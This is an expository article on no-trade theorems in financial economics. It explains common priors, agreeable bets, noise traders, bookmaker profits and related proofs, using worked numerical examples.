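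They also prove that when markets reopen after the news, there is always an equilibrium in which the price change reveals everything the traders jointly know about payoffs. Other equilibria may reveal less, but even in those, a trader's own signal no longer affects their beliefs once they have seen the price change.

In state 3 of the five-state example, both traders value the asset at 1/3. But trader 1 knows that the state is at most 3 and trader 2 knows that it is at least 3, so if they pooled their information they would know that the asset is worthless. A fully revealing price would fall from 0.4 to 0 in state 3 and rise to 0.5 in every other state, without anyone trading.

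Milgrom and Stokey found this conclusion disturbing because it leaves unclear why anyone would gather information they cannot profit from, and how information gets into prices if informed people do not trade. Grossman and Stiglitz had already shown, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that a competitive market with costly information and fully revealing prices has no equilibrium. If prices reveal everything, nobody will pay for information. But if nobody pays, prices reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by buying information that is cheap enough.

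### Speculation and resale

*On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) reached a similar result for traders who learn from a market price. In its purely speculative market, gains and losses sum to zero, and nobody can use the asset to hedge because its payoff is uncorrelated with their other wealth. The traders have a common prior and know how the price depends on everyone's news. Risk-averse traders do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but do not expect to gain.

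The proof again uses averages. Anyone can decline to trade, so each trader must expect a gain of at least zero given their news and the price. Each trader's average gain over all the news consistent with that price is therefore also at least zero. These average gains add up to zero, so each must be zero. Tirole illustrates this with a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only someone with a counterexample would accept, so the speaker should not make the offer.

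Speculators often hope to profit from resale, as some of Palm's buyers may have done. Tirole considers an asset that pays 1 a year, held by traders who value next year's money at half of this year's, so that the asset is worth 1. Suppose its price is 2 this year, then 3, 5, 9 and so on. Each buyer breaks even by collecting the payment and selling a year later. A buyer who pays 2 receives 1 + 3 = 4 next year, which is worth 2 today. But if only two traders trade the asset, each has to sell for good at some point. The first owner can secure 2 by selling and never buying again, and the other can secure 0 by buying once, reselling and never buying again. Together they would have 2 from an asset worth 1, so their plans are inconsistent. Such bubbles can exist with an endless supply of new buyers, but Tirole proves that they cannot exist among finitely many traders who plan ahead.

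### What the proofs need

| Result | Beliefs | What the traders know about each other | Other reasons to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | common prior | each other's probabilities, as common knowledge | not relevant |
| Sebenius and Geanakoplos | common prior | that both expect to gain, as common knowledge | none, because both are risk-neutral and the payments cancel out |
| Milgrom and Stokey | concordant | that the trade is feasible and acceptable, as common knowledge | none, because the initial allocation is efficient |
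| Tirole | common prior | how the price depends on everyone's news | none, because nobody can hedge |

Conversely, in finite models, traders who can never agree on a bet must have a common prior. The proof uses a separation argument rather than averaging. If the two traders had different priors over the five states, the averaging step would fail, though this alone would not guarantee a trade. Real traders can at best come close to common knowledge.

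All four proofs also assume that people draw conclusions from news they have not received. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. Three states *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Trader 1 wins 1 from trader 2 in state *b* and loses 1 in the other two. In state *b*, trader 1 learns that the state is *b*. In state *a*, trader 1 learns only that the state is not *c*, and in state *c* only that it is not *a*.

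In state *a*, a careful trader would reason that they would have known if the state were *b*, so it must be *a*. Trader 1 misses this, always thinks *b* is the most likely state, and always bets, losing 1/7 on average. Trader 1 would have done better with no information. Trader 2, who learns nothing, also always bets and gains 1/7 on average. The traders have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that both will bet.

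### Noise traders and hedgers

Tirole lists four kinds of people who can restore trade: those who like risk, those with different priors, those who trade irrationally or regardless of the price, and those who want to hedge. Economists usually call the third group noise traders.

Suppose a noise trader who buys at 0.4 in every state joins the five-state market. Trader 1 receives an order to buy that comes from the noise trader with probability *q* and otherwise from trader 2, and cannot tell which. An order always arrives in states 1 and 2, but arrives only with probability *q* in state 3. Given an order, trader 1 values the asset at 1/(2 + *q*), which is below 0.4 if *q* is more than one half. If *q* is 0.75, trader 1 gains 0.033 on average in states 1 to 3 by offering to sell, trader 2 gains 0.017, and the noise trader loses 0.05. Traders 1 and 2 can trade with each other on their different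 news because trader 1 might be selling to the noise trader.

Grossman and Stiglitz solve their own puzzle in the same way. They let the supply of the asset vary at random, so uninformed traders cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or low supply. Prices then reveal only part of what informed traders know, and informed traders earn enough to pay for their information.

Hedging restores trade without anyone making a mistake. Suppose trader 2 owes money in states 1 and 4, so a little extra money is worth three times as much to them in those states as in the others. Trader 2 would pay up to 3/4 per unit for a small amount of the asset after learning that the state is 1 or 2, and up to 3/5 after learning that it is 3, 4 or 5. Trader 1 never values it at more than 1/2. At a price of 0.55 both are willing to trade in every state, so their willingness is common knowledge and an acceptance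 reveals nothing. Trader 2 expects to lose money on the purchase but buys the asset as insurance. At 0.4 the trade would still fail, because trader 1 would refuse to sell in states 4 and 5. If trader 2 had learned that the state was 3, 4 or 5, they would therefore infer from an offer that the asset was worthless.

It is less clear who the noise traders are. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, point out that job losses and deaths explain sales of shares better than purchases. Hedging may explain trades in currencies or stock indexes, but few people need a particular share for hedging, because it has close substitutes. Some noise traders may be professional money managers. In the model in Dow and Gorton's *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (1994), clients cannot distinguish a manager who has good reasons not to trade from one who has done no work, so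 some managers trade without good reason. A small amount of hedging can support a large amount of this trading, even though everyone is rational.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes a market in which irrational noise traders can survive instead of losing their money to better-informed traders and disappearing. Their changing beliefs make prices unpredictable, which deters arbitrageurs from betting heavily against them. They can even earn higher expected returns than rational investors by bearing the risk that they create. Such profitable noise traders would not fit Grossman and Stiglitz's kind of explanation, in which noise traders' average losses pay for other traders' research. Unless economists can identify noise traders independently of the trading they are supposed to explain, almost any volume of trade is consistent with the no-trade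 theorems.

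## Four states, no common prior, and a bookmaker's certain profit

Traders who lack a common prior may want to bet with each other even if nobody is hedging or trading at random. Hellman and Pintér give an example with four states. Trader 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4, and thinks the two states in each pair equally likely. Trader 2 cannot tell state 1 from state 4, and thinks them equally likely. Trader 2 also cannot tell state 2 from state 3, but is certain in either state that the state is 2.

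No single prior fits all these beliefs. Trader 1's posteriors require states 1 and 2 to have the same prior probability, and likewise states 3 and 4. Trader 2's posteriors do the same for states 1 and 4, so all four probabilities must be equal. But trader 2 rules out state 3, so state 3 must have probability zero. All four probabilities would then be zero, which is impossible because they must add up to 1.

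Each trader's own beliefs are consistent. The contradiction appears only when someone combines the two traders' beliefs, using trader 1's to compare state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, and trader 2's to compare state 2 with 3 and state 4 with 1.

Suppose a bet pays trader 1 the amounts 2, −1, 4 and −3 in the four states, and trader 2 takes the other side. Trader 1 expects to gain (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in states 1 and 2, and (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 in states 3 and 4. Trader 2 expects to gain (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 in states 1 and 4, and in states 2 and 3 is sure of winning 1. Theorists call this an agreeable bet because every trader expects to gain from it in every state.

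In the five-state market, trader 1 withdrew after working out that trader 2 would refuse to trade in state 3. That reasoning does not help here because trader 2 accepts in all four states, so trader 1 learns nothing from the acceptance.

Suppose a bookmaker arranges the bet and charges each trader 0.25. Every type still expects to gain at least 0.25.

| State | Trader 1 receives | Trader 2 receives | Trader 1 after the fee | Trader 2 after the fee | Bookmaker |
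|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.75 | −2.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 3.75 | −4.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 3 | −3.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 |

The bookmaker collects 0.5 in every state, so it needs no beliefs about which state is likely. The two traders together lose 0.5 in every state, so for them as a pair, refusing strictly dominates accepting. Accepting is not dominated for either trader individually, because trader 1 gains in states 1 and 3 and trader 2 gains in states 2 and 4.

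Trader 2's certainty makes the example simple, but the bookmaker's profit does not depend on it. A common prior exists only if trader 2 assigns probability one half to state 2 when the true state is 2 or 3. If that probability is 0.6, a bet that pays trader 1 10, −9, 12 and −11 in states 1 to 4 still gives every type an expected gain of at least 0.5. The stakes are larger because the traders' beliefs are closer to having a common prior.

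### The theorem and its proofs

With finitely many traders and states, the traders have either a common prior or an agreeable bet, but never both. The averaging argument used for Sebenius and Geanakoplos's result shows why they cannot have both. The remaining step is to show that traders without a common prior always have an agreeable bet.

Samet's proof starts from each trader's set of priors, which contains every weighted mixture of that trader's posteriors. Hellman and Pintér justify this definition by showing that a dealer can make a certain profit from anyone with a different prior. Suppose a trader will learn either that the state is 1 or 2, or that it is 3. If she learns that it is 1 or 2, she will give those states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Before the news, she gives the three states probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A dealer offers her a ticket that pays her 1 in state 1 and makes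 her pay 9 in state 2. She values it at 0.1 and buys it for 0.09. If she then learns that the state is 1 or 2, she values the ticket at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and is willing to hand it back for nothing. If the state is 3, the ticket pays nothing, so she loses 0.09 in every case.

In the four-state example, each trader has two posteriors, so each trader's set of priors is a line segment. Trader 1's segment runs from (½, ½, 0, 0) to (0, 0, ½, ½), and trader 2's from (½, 0, 0, ½) to (0, 1, 0, 0). The segments do not meet, so the traders have no common prior. The closest points are (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) on trader 1's segment and (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.3) on trader 2's.

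As with the impossible stock price, the step between the closest points gives the profitable trade. The step from trader 2's point to trader 1's is (0.05, −0.05, 0.15, −0.15). Multiplying it by 20 gives payments to trader 1 of 1, −1, 3 and −3. Trader 1 then expects to break even in every state, and trader 2 expects to gain 1. If trader 2 also pays trader 1 a fixed 0.5, the payments become 1.5, −0.5, 3.5 and −2.5, and every type expects to gain 0.5.

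Samet's argument works the same way for any two traders. If their sets of priors have no prior in common, a plane separates the sets, and its coefficients are the payments in an agreeable bet. Each of a trader's posteriors is also one of that trader's priors, so it lies on that trader's side of the plane.

Three traders may have no common prior even though any two of them do. Suppose there are three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. Trader 1 cannot tell *a* from *b* and thinks *a* is twice as likely as *b*. Trader 2 cannot tell *b* from *c* and thinks *b* is twice as likely as *c*. Trader 3 cannot tell *c* from *a* and thinks *c* is twice as likely as *a*. Traders 1 and 2 have the common prior (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and each of the other pairs has one too. But all three traders have no common prior, because no prior can make *a* more likely than *b*, *b* more likely than *c*, and *c* more likely than *a*.

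All three of these traders can agree on a bet together, although no two of them can. Each trader wins 4 in the likelier of the two states they cannot tell apart, loses 5 in the other, and receives 1 in the state they can recognise. The payments add up to zero in every state, and every type expects to gain 1. In the general proof, Samet combines all the traders' priors into a single point in a larger space. A separation argument in that space guarantees only that the traders' expected gains have a positive sum. Fixed side payments then divide this total so that each trader expects to gain.

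Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, restates a proof by Farkas' lemma. The unknowns are the payments to each trader in each state. They must add up to at most zero in every state, and no type may expect to lose. By the lemma, either some such payments give at least one type an expected gain, or there are positive weights λ, one for each type, and weights φ of zero or more, one for each state, such that

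λ(type) × (that type's probability for the state) = φ(state)

for every trader and every state, where the type is the one the trader has in that state. If one scales the weights so that the φs add up to 1, they are a common prior, and each λ is the prior probability of that type. The φs correspond to the state prices in the market for the bond and the stock. In the four-state example, the equations force every φ to be zero, so the payments must exist.

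### How the theorem was found and overlooked

According to Morris's 2020 note, the result first appeared in the second chapter of his 1991 doctoral thesis. It showed that a common prior is necessary to prevent bets, the converse of Sebenius and Geanakoplos's theorem that a common prior is sufficient. Morris writes that he "foolishly" attached little importance to it because it seemed straightforward. The article published in *Econometrica* in 1994 concentrated on risk-averse traders, and the risk-neutral result became one part of a lemma in the appendix.

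Morris apparently did not know of Nau and McCardle's similar result at the time. Yossi Feinberg, a student of Aumann's, proved the theorem independently in a 1996 thesis, using the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, and published it in 2000. Morris recalls that Samet found both proofs mysterious and looked for a geometric one. Samet's three-page note, prompted partly by Feinberg's thesis, came out in 1998.

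Morris and Feinberg interpreted the theorem differently in their theses. Morris imagined traders who had started with priors, and concluded that different priors do not always lead to trade. Feinberg wanted to describe a common prior using only people's current beliefs.

### Three strengths of common prior

A model can have a common prior that gives zero probability to states where the traders would still agree to bet. Hellman and Pintér illustrate this with another four-state example, in which both traders can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. In states 1 and 2, both think the two states equally likely. In states 3 and 4, trader 1 still thinks them equally likely, but trader 2 is certain of state 3. The only common prior is (½, ½, 0, 0). No bet is agreeable in every state, because the traders have the same beliefs in states 1 and 2. But if the true state is 3 or 4, they can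 agree to a bet in which trader 1 pays trader 2 1 unit in state 3 and trader 2 pays trader 1 2 units in state 4. Trader 1 expects to gain 0.5 and trader 2 expects to gain 1.

A stronger condition, the existence of a universal common prior, prevents this bet. Hellman and Pintér call a set of states a common certainty component if, whenever the true state is in the set, every trader is certain that it is. A universal common prior gives every such component a positive probability. In the example, it would have to give {3, 4} a positive probability, but the traders disagree there, so no universal common prior exists.

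Even a universal common prior may give zero probability to one trader's type. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, describe a game theorist who knows how to spell the name Harsanyi and a second person who is certain that the spelling is "Harsaniy" and that they both agree about this. The model has two states, one for each spelling. A prior that gives the wrong spelling a probability of 1 is consistent with both people's beliefs, because the game theorist's type that knows the correct spelling has a prior probability of zero. The second person would expect to lose nothing by promising to pay the game theorist 1 if the spelling turned out to be "Harsanyi". A strong common prior, which gives every type a positive probability, also rules out such promises.

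| Kind of common prior | What must have positive probability | Bet that exists exactly when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| common prior | no particular state or type | agreeable: every type expects to gain |
| universal | every common certainty component | weakly agreeable: in at least one state, everyone is certain that all expect to gain, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on |
| strong | every type of every trader | acceptable: no type expects to lose, and at least one expects to gain |

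The first and last rows match the two kinds of state prices, nonnegative and strictly positive. Samet and Feinberg used the weakest kind of common prior, while Morris used the strongest. The choice can matter, because someone who has checked only that a common prior exists cannot conclude that the traders will not bet in the actual state.

Hellman and Pintér add an outsider with no private information, who offers each trader bets that no type expects to lose on. They call the outsider's beliefs a money pump if the outsider expects to profit overall. An outsider whose beliefs are a common prior cannot expect a profit, but one with any other beliefs can. Suppose the four states are equally likely under the traders' common prior, and the outsider gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The outsider expects to make 0.6 from an even bet with trader 1 on state 1 against state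 2, but loses if the state is 2. A bookmaker can be certain of a profit only if no common prior exists, and then the profit is certain whatever the bookmaker believes.

### What a prior means when nothing came before

Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from a common prior and claimed that equilibrium was an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that the claim fails on either of two interpretations of the model. If the states are only a notation for people's beliefs about beliefs, there was no earlier stage, and neither the common prior nor an equilibrium distribution over all the states has a clear meaning. If there was one, Gul argues, people must have had probabilities for their own future actions, and the theory is no longer Bayesian. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in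 Game Theory*, explains that this conflicts with Leonard Savage's standard version of Bayesian decision theory, in which a state describes only what the decision-maker does not choose, whereas Aumann's states include everyone's choices.

Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica*, defending the common prior as expressing the idea that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Bonanno and Nehring answered the objection about meaning more directly, using one of Gul's own examples.

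Gul's example has the same information cells as the bookmaker's four states. It is raining in states 1 and 2 and dry in states 3 and 4. Trader 1 knows whether it is raining. Trader 2 gives rain a probability of 0.5 in states 1 and 4, and 0.4 in states 2 and 3. Trader 1 does not know which probability trader 2 holds and thinks the two equally likely. This setup is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs, because it would have to make the four states equally likely, and trader 2 would then give rain a probability of 0.5 in states 2 and 3, not 0.4.

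Aumann's agreement theorem does not reveal the problem, because there is no uncertain event for which both traders' probabilities are common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring look at expected values instead. Suppose an asset pays 22 cents in state 1, nothing in state 2, 20 cents in state 3 and 2 cents in state 4. In every state, trader 1 values it at 11 cents and trader 2 at 12 cents. These values are common knowledge, and at a price of 11.5 cents both traders want to trade.

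If people know all of each other's beliefs, a common prior means that their beliefs are the same. Bonanno and Nehring propose that, when people know less, it means that they agree about every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge, including expected values like these. This definition doesn't refer to an earlier stage, so it answers Gul's complaint that nobody could say what accepting a common prior meant. However, it applies only to pairs of people, and Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether their extension to larger groups is equally natural. It is also too weak to support Aumann's theorem about equilibrium, which also requires that nobody holds false beliefs and that everyone believes this, believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

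Knowing what the common prior assumption means does not show that rational people must satisfy it. Neither trader in the rain example has made a mistake in their reasoning, and each would willingly pay a bookmaker's small fee. Hédoin considers Aumann's defence purely formal for a similar reason, and suggests reinterpreting the common prior as an assumption that people reason in the same way.

### What finite levels of belief can reveal

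Even if a common prior is a property of present beliefs, asking traders about those beliefs may not reveal whether they have one. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that in models with finitely many states, asking traders what they believe, what they think the others believe, and so on, up to any finite level, can show only whether some trader gives zero probability to something that another thinks possible.

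Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3, and a potential buyer gives it 1/3. Neither has private information, and their beliefs are common knowledge. The owner values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, so both expect to gain 1/6 from a sale at 3/2.

Lipman shows how to reproduce these beliefs up to any chosen level in a model with a common prior by making copies of the two states and replacing the difference in priors with a difference in information. Reproducing two levels requires four copies of each state. In the table, the asset is worth 1 in states L1 to L4 and 2 in states H1 to H4, and all eight states are equally likely.

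| Trader | States the trader cannot tell apart | Value to the trader |
|---|---|---|
| owner | L1, L2, H1 | 4/3 |
| owner | L3, L4, H2 | 4/3 |
| owner | H3, H4 | 2 |
| buyer | L1, H1, H2 | 5/3 |
| buyer | L2, H3, H4 | 5/3 |
| buyer | L3, L4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is L1. The owner values the asset at 4/3 and is certain that the buyer values it at 5/3, because the buyer does so in L1, L2 and H1. Similarly, the buyer is certain of the owner's value. These valuations and beliefs about valuations are the same as the original pair's, but the traders' beliefs differ at the next level. The owner thinks the state may be L2. In L2, the buyer would think the state might be H3, where the owner would know that the asset is worth 2.

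This remote possibility is enough to remove the gains from trade. The owner will not sell at 3/2 in H3 or H4. A buyer who sees {L2, H3, H4} can therefore buy only in L2, where the asset is worth 1, and should refuse. By the same reasoning, an owner who sees {L3, L4, H2} can sell only in H2 and should refuse too. The remaining sales take place in L1 and H1, where the asset is worth 3/2 on average, so neither trader expects to gain.

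Lipman's construction uses 1,024 copies of each state to match ten levels of belief. It cannot match every level, because a full hierarchy of beliefs determines whether a common prior exists. Economists already knew that the no-trade theorems fail without a common prior, and also when the gains from trade are known only to some finite level rather than commonly known. Lipman concludes that these two failures are the same result.

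The interview would therefore never expose the traders in Gul's rain example, since they agree about what is possible, but it would expose the pair who paid the bookmaker. In that pair, trader 2 never gives state 3 any probability, while trader 1 sometimes gives it probability one half and knows that trader 2 gives it none.

Even so, any beliefs are arbitrarily close to beliefs with a common prior, if "close" means having nearly the same probabilities up to a high level. For the pair who paid the bookmaker, raising trader 2's probability for state 3 from zero to a tiny positive number is enough. Lipman warns against concluding that common priors are the normal case, because a tiny difference in this sense can produce completely different behaviour, as it does for the owner and the buyer. Hellman and Samet, in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, measure closeness differently, by fixing what each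 trader can distinguish and varying the traders' probabilities, in a model that does not split into separate common-knowledge sets. Every choice of probabilities has a common prior if making any trader's information finer would split the model, and hardly any choice does otherwise.

In small examples, whether the traders' odds always fit a common prior depends on whether the links between states form a loop. If trader 1 confuses only states 1 and 2, and trader 2 only states 2 and 3, one can build a common prior link by link from any odds they hold. In the bookmaker's example, the links form a loop from state 1 through 2, 3 and 4 and back to 1, so a common prior exists only if the odds of each state against the next multiply to 1 around the loop.

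### Infinitely many states

Feinberg proved that the theorem also holds for infinite sets of states that are compact (loosely, no sequence of states runs off to infinity). He also found a non-compact case with neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet.

This can happen with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trader 1 recognises state 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, and so on. Trader 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. Both think the states in each pair are equally likely. A common prior would have to give every state the same probability, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. Now suppose a bet gives every type an expected gain of at least 1. Trader 1 must win at least 1 in state 1, so trader 2 must win at least 3 in state 2, trader 1 at least 5 in state 3, and so on without limit. Theorists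 require the stakes to be limited, which rules out such a bet.

Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, restore the theorem by allowing a wider class of priors, called charges. The probabilities in a charge must add up correctly for any finite number of separate events, but need not for infinitely many. One example is a fair draw from all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to come up. This is a common prior for the row of states. The traders need not have started with such strange beliefs, since the existence of a common prior means only that their present beliefs leave no room for an agreeable bet. The paper also extends the theorem to priors that are only nearly common.

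*Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* discusses models in which the traders have a common prior over the whole model but not within any of its common-knowledge sets, each of which has probability zero. In such a model, traders may be unable to agree on a trade before the news arrives but able to agree on one afterwards.

In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér extend Morris's version of the theorem, which concerns acceptable bets, to all infinite models. It holds for both ordinary probabilities and charges, so it is more robust than the version about agreeable bets. But they also show that no prior can fill the role that the strong common prior has in finite models.

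They compare two models built from rows of states like the one above, with a separate row for every number between 0 and 1. In one model, both traders again think the states in each pair equally likely. A bet on a single row that pays trader 1 the amounts 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on is acceptable, because trader 1 is certain to win in state 1 and every other type expects to break even. In the other model, trader 1 gives the lower-numbered state a probability of 2/3 in certain pairs, which lie further and further apart along each row. The stakes have to double at each of these pairs for trader 1 to break even, so they grow without limit and no acceptable bet exists.

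The two models have the same unique common prior. It gives probability zero to every countable set of states, including every row, so it cannot determine whether the traders will bet.

Hellman and Pintér connect this result to the dispute between Gul and Aumann. They argue that in infinite models the earlier stage may be meaningless even as a convenient fiction, and that economists should speak of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior. Their replacement condition compares the positions of the traders' sets of priors. They admit that it looks strange and has no intuitive interpretation. Its meaning comes almost entirely from the theorem that the condition holds exactly when there is no acceptable bet.

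## Traders with different priors who still do not trade

In the five-state market, both traders started with a probability of 1/5 on every state. Their news led them to value the asset differently, but each withdrew after considering why the other was willing to trade. Suppose trader 1 instead starts with 1/6 on each of states 1, 2 and 3 and 1/4 on each of states 4 and 5. The traders now have different priors, but trader 1's posteriors do not change, so every valuation is the same as before. Each trader withdraws for the same reasons, and there is still no price at which both expect to gain.

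The new prior matters only before the news arrives. Trader 1 then values the asset at 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.417, and trader 2 values it at 0.4, so trader 2 would sell to trader 1 at 0.41. They disagree about which news trader 1 will receive. Trader 1 thinks the two pieces of news are equally likely, while trader 2 gives "1, 2 or 3" a probability of 0.6. After the news arrives, trader 1 knows which piece it was, so this disagreement no longer gives them a reason to trade.

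### Disagreement about one's own news

A prior contains a posterior for each piece of news a trader might receive and the probability of receiving it. The theorem that traders without a common prior always have an agreeable bet concerns only the posteriors. In Morris's version, traders can assign any positive probabilities to their own types, and changing those probabilities does not affect whether an agreeable bet exists once everyone knows their own type.

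The name "common prior assumption" can mislead, because two traders with different priors can satisfy the condition, as the traders in the five-state market now do. In his thesis, Morris followed Harsanyi and wrote of "consistent priors", because the traders need not have the same prior. Economists have usually called the same condition the common prior assumption since Feinberg's thesis.

Before the news arrives, the traders might bet directly on what trader 1 will learn. Suppose trader 1 pays trader 2 0.45 if the news is "1, 2 or 3" and receives 0.55 otherwise. Each expects to gain 0.05. But if nobody else ever sees the news, trader 1 can always announce "4 or 5" and collect 0.55, so trader 2 should refuse. This is one reason different priors lead to fewer trades than one might expect. Morris recalls that his thesis concentrated on restrictions like this one, where signals are private and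 contracts must give people a reason to report them honestly.

### Betting before the news and after it

Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, asked which differences in priors lead risk-averse traders to trade at each stage: before private signals arrive, after they arrive, and after everyone has seen every signal. The answer depends on which contracts the traders could have signed earlier.

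Suppose Carol and Dan each have a wealth of 1 and logarithmic utility, and both think a firm's product has an even chance of selling. Next week the firm will announce whether it is hiring, and both think the two announcements are equally likely. Carol thinks firms hire when they expect success, so hiring would raise her probability that the product will sell to 0.8, and no hiring would lower it to 0.2. Dan thinks this firm hires when it is in trouble, so his probabilities are the reverse.

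If Carol and Dan can trade only a claim that pays 1 if the product sells, they have no reason to trade today, because they agree about its value and dislike risk. After a hiring announcement, they trade the claim at 0.5. Carol ends up with 1.6 if the product sells and 0.4 if it flops, and Dan has the reverse.

Now suppose they can also sign contracts today that depend on the announcement. A claim on each of the four combinations of announcement and outcome costs 0.25. Carol arranges to have 1.6 in the two combinations she thinks likely, which are hiring with a sale and no hiring with a flop, and 0.4 in the other two. When the firm announces that it is hiring, she considers a sale four times as likely as a flop, but an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her after a flop. She therefore values the claim on a sale at 0.5, and so does Dan, so neither wants to trade. Their holdings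 are the same as in the first case, but they traded before the announcement instead of after it.

Dow, Madrigal and Werlang (1990) proved a theorem about the second case, which Neeman (1996) summarises in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*. Whatever the traders' priors, if their initial allocation is efficient with respect to every possible contract, including contracts on signals, then once the news arrives it can never be common knowledge that another allocation would be better for everyone. If it were, the traders could have agreed on the trade in a contract signed before the news, as in Milgrom and Stokey's proof, so the initial allocation would not have been efficient. Each trader would judge that contract an improvement by their own prior, so nobody has to compare priors.

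Morris assumes the first case, in which the initial allocation is efficient only with respect to contracts on payoff-relevant events, so differences in priors can cause trade. Zhang (2011), in slides on Morris's article, sets out roughly how much agreement is needed to avoid trade at each stage. Before the signals arrive, if traders can sign contracts on them, their beliefs must be concordant in Milgrom and Stokey's sense. Carol and Dan's are not, because Carol gives a firm with a successful product a 0.8 chance of hiring and Dan gives it 0.2. After the private signals arrive, it is enough for the traders' posteriors to be ones that concordant beliefs could have produced, so the weights on their own signals no longer matter. When all the signals are public, only beliefs about payoffs given those signals matter, because nobody can still bet on which signals will appear.

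### Common knowledge of rationality

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that economists widely misunderstand the role of common priors. They conclude that speculative trade is impossible if the traders' rationality is common knowledge, even when their priors differ. This seems to contradict the theorem on agreeable bets. The bookmaker's two customers had no common prior, both expected to gain in every state, and neither was reasoning badly.

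Whether there is a real conflict depends on how trade and rationality are defined, and the abstract defines neither. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistencies of Beliefs*, cite Gizatulina and Hellman's article to support the point that "no trade" and "no betting" are not quite the same, although many economists use the terms interchangeably.

Neeman's definitions offer one way to reconcile the results. In his model, trade happens when one trader's order to buy meets the other's order to sell. A trader is rational if their action maximises their expected utility given their information and the other trader's strategy. If both are rational in every state and the initial allocation is efficient, neither can strictly prefer trading to not trading, even if trade is only possible and not common knowledge. The proof again averages each trader's gains over all their information cells. Neeman assumes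 a common prior, but remarks that his argument works without one and that different priors alone are not enough to produce trade.

The important assumption is that the initial allocation is efficient. Every allocation is efficient for risk-neutral traders with a common prior, including one with no bets, but having no bets is inefficient if their priors differ. The bookmaker's customers each expect to gain from the bet whatever the news is, so they would also have expected to gain before the news and could have agreed on the bet then. With no limit on the stakes, they would always want a larger bet, so no efficient allocation exists and a theorem that assumes one doesn't apply. Risk-averse traders, or traders with limited wealth, would stop increasing their bets at some point, and news alone would then give them no further reason to trade.

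On this interpretation the two theorems are compatible. Agreeable bets exist for traders who have not yet bet on their differences, while trade is impossible for those who have already made every bet they wanted. Gizatulina and Hellman's conclusion would then be correct but narrower than it sounds, because different priors would still cause speculation before the news arrives.

The abstract also leaves open whether rational traders must know each other's strategies. Neeman points out that if they need only hold beliefs compatible with common knowledge of rationality, as in rationalizability, trade is possible even when everyone's rationality is common knowledge. He finds this a weak explanation for markets in which the same people trade repeatedly, because these traders would learn how the others behave.

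Gizatulina and Hellman's other main result is that trade becomes acceptable if at least one party assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. The five-state market shows how this can happen, with either prior for trader 1. Suppose the price is 0.49, and trader 1 has learned that the state is 1, 2 or 3. If trader 1 is certain that trader 2 buys only in states 1 and 2, the asset is worth 0.5 if trader 2 buys, so trader 1 will not sell. But if trader 1 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that trader 2 would buy by mistake in state 3, the asset is worth only 1/2.05, or about 0.488, when trader 2 buys, so trader 1 sells. In states 1 and 2, both traders then expect to gain, and neither has made a mistake.

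Neeman compares this to a trader who might be late for work, leaving a junior colleague to buy an asset instead of selling it. Trade requires only that somebody suspects this happened, or suspects that somebody else suspects it. Different priors make such doubts easier to model, because each trader can be certain of their own rationality while doubting the other's.

### An expert at the oil well

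Private information can also prevent some kinds of agreement whatever the traders' priors are. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, studies a security whose value depends on the state. The traders' priors may differ, but each gives every state a positive probability. In his model, there is common knowledge trade if the traders' exact expected values are common knowledge and at least two of them differ.

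One of his examples is a security linked to a new oil well. An expert with access to the well can run tests that give her a range of possible values and reveal whether the well is dry. Suppose the well is worth 0, 4 or 10 million dollars, the expert's tests cannot tell 4 from 10, and an investor has no information about which value is correct. The expert values the well at 0 if it is dry and otherwise at between 4 and 10 million dollars, whatever her prior. The investor cannot tell whether the well is dry, so the expert's value cannot be common knowledge.

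Galanis calls a security "threshold verifiable" if there is a number, the threshold, such that a trader has one possible information cell where every value is strictly below it and another where every value is strictly above it. For the well, any number between 0 and 4 works. The trader's expected value is then below the threshold in one cell and above it in the other, so the expected value cannot be common knowledge.

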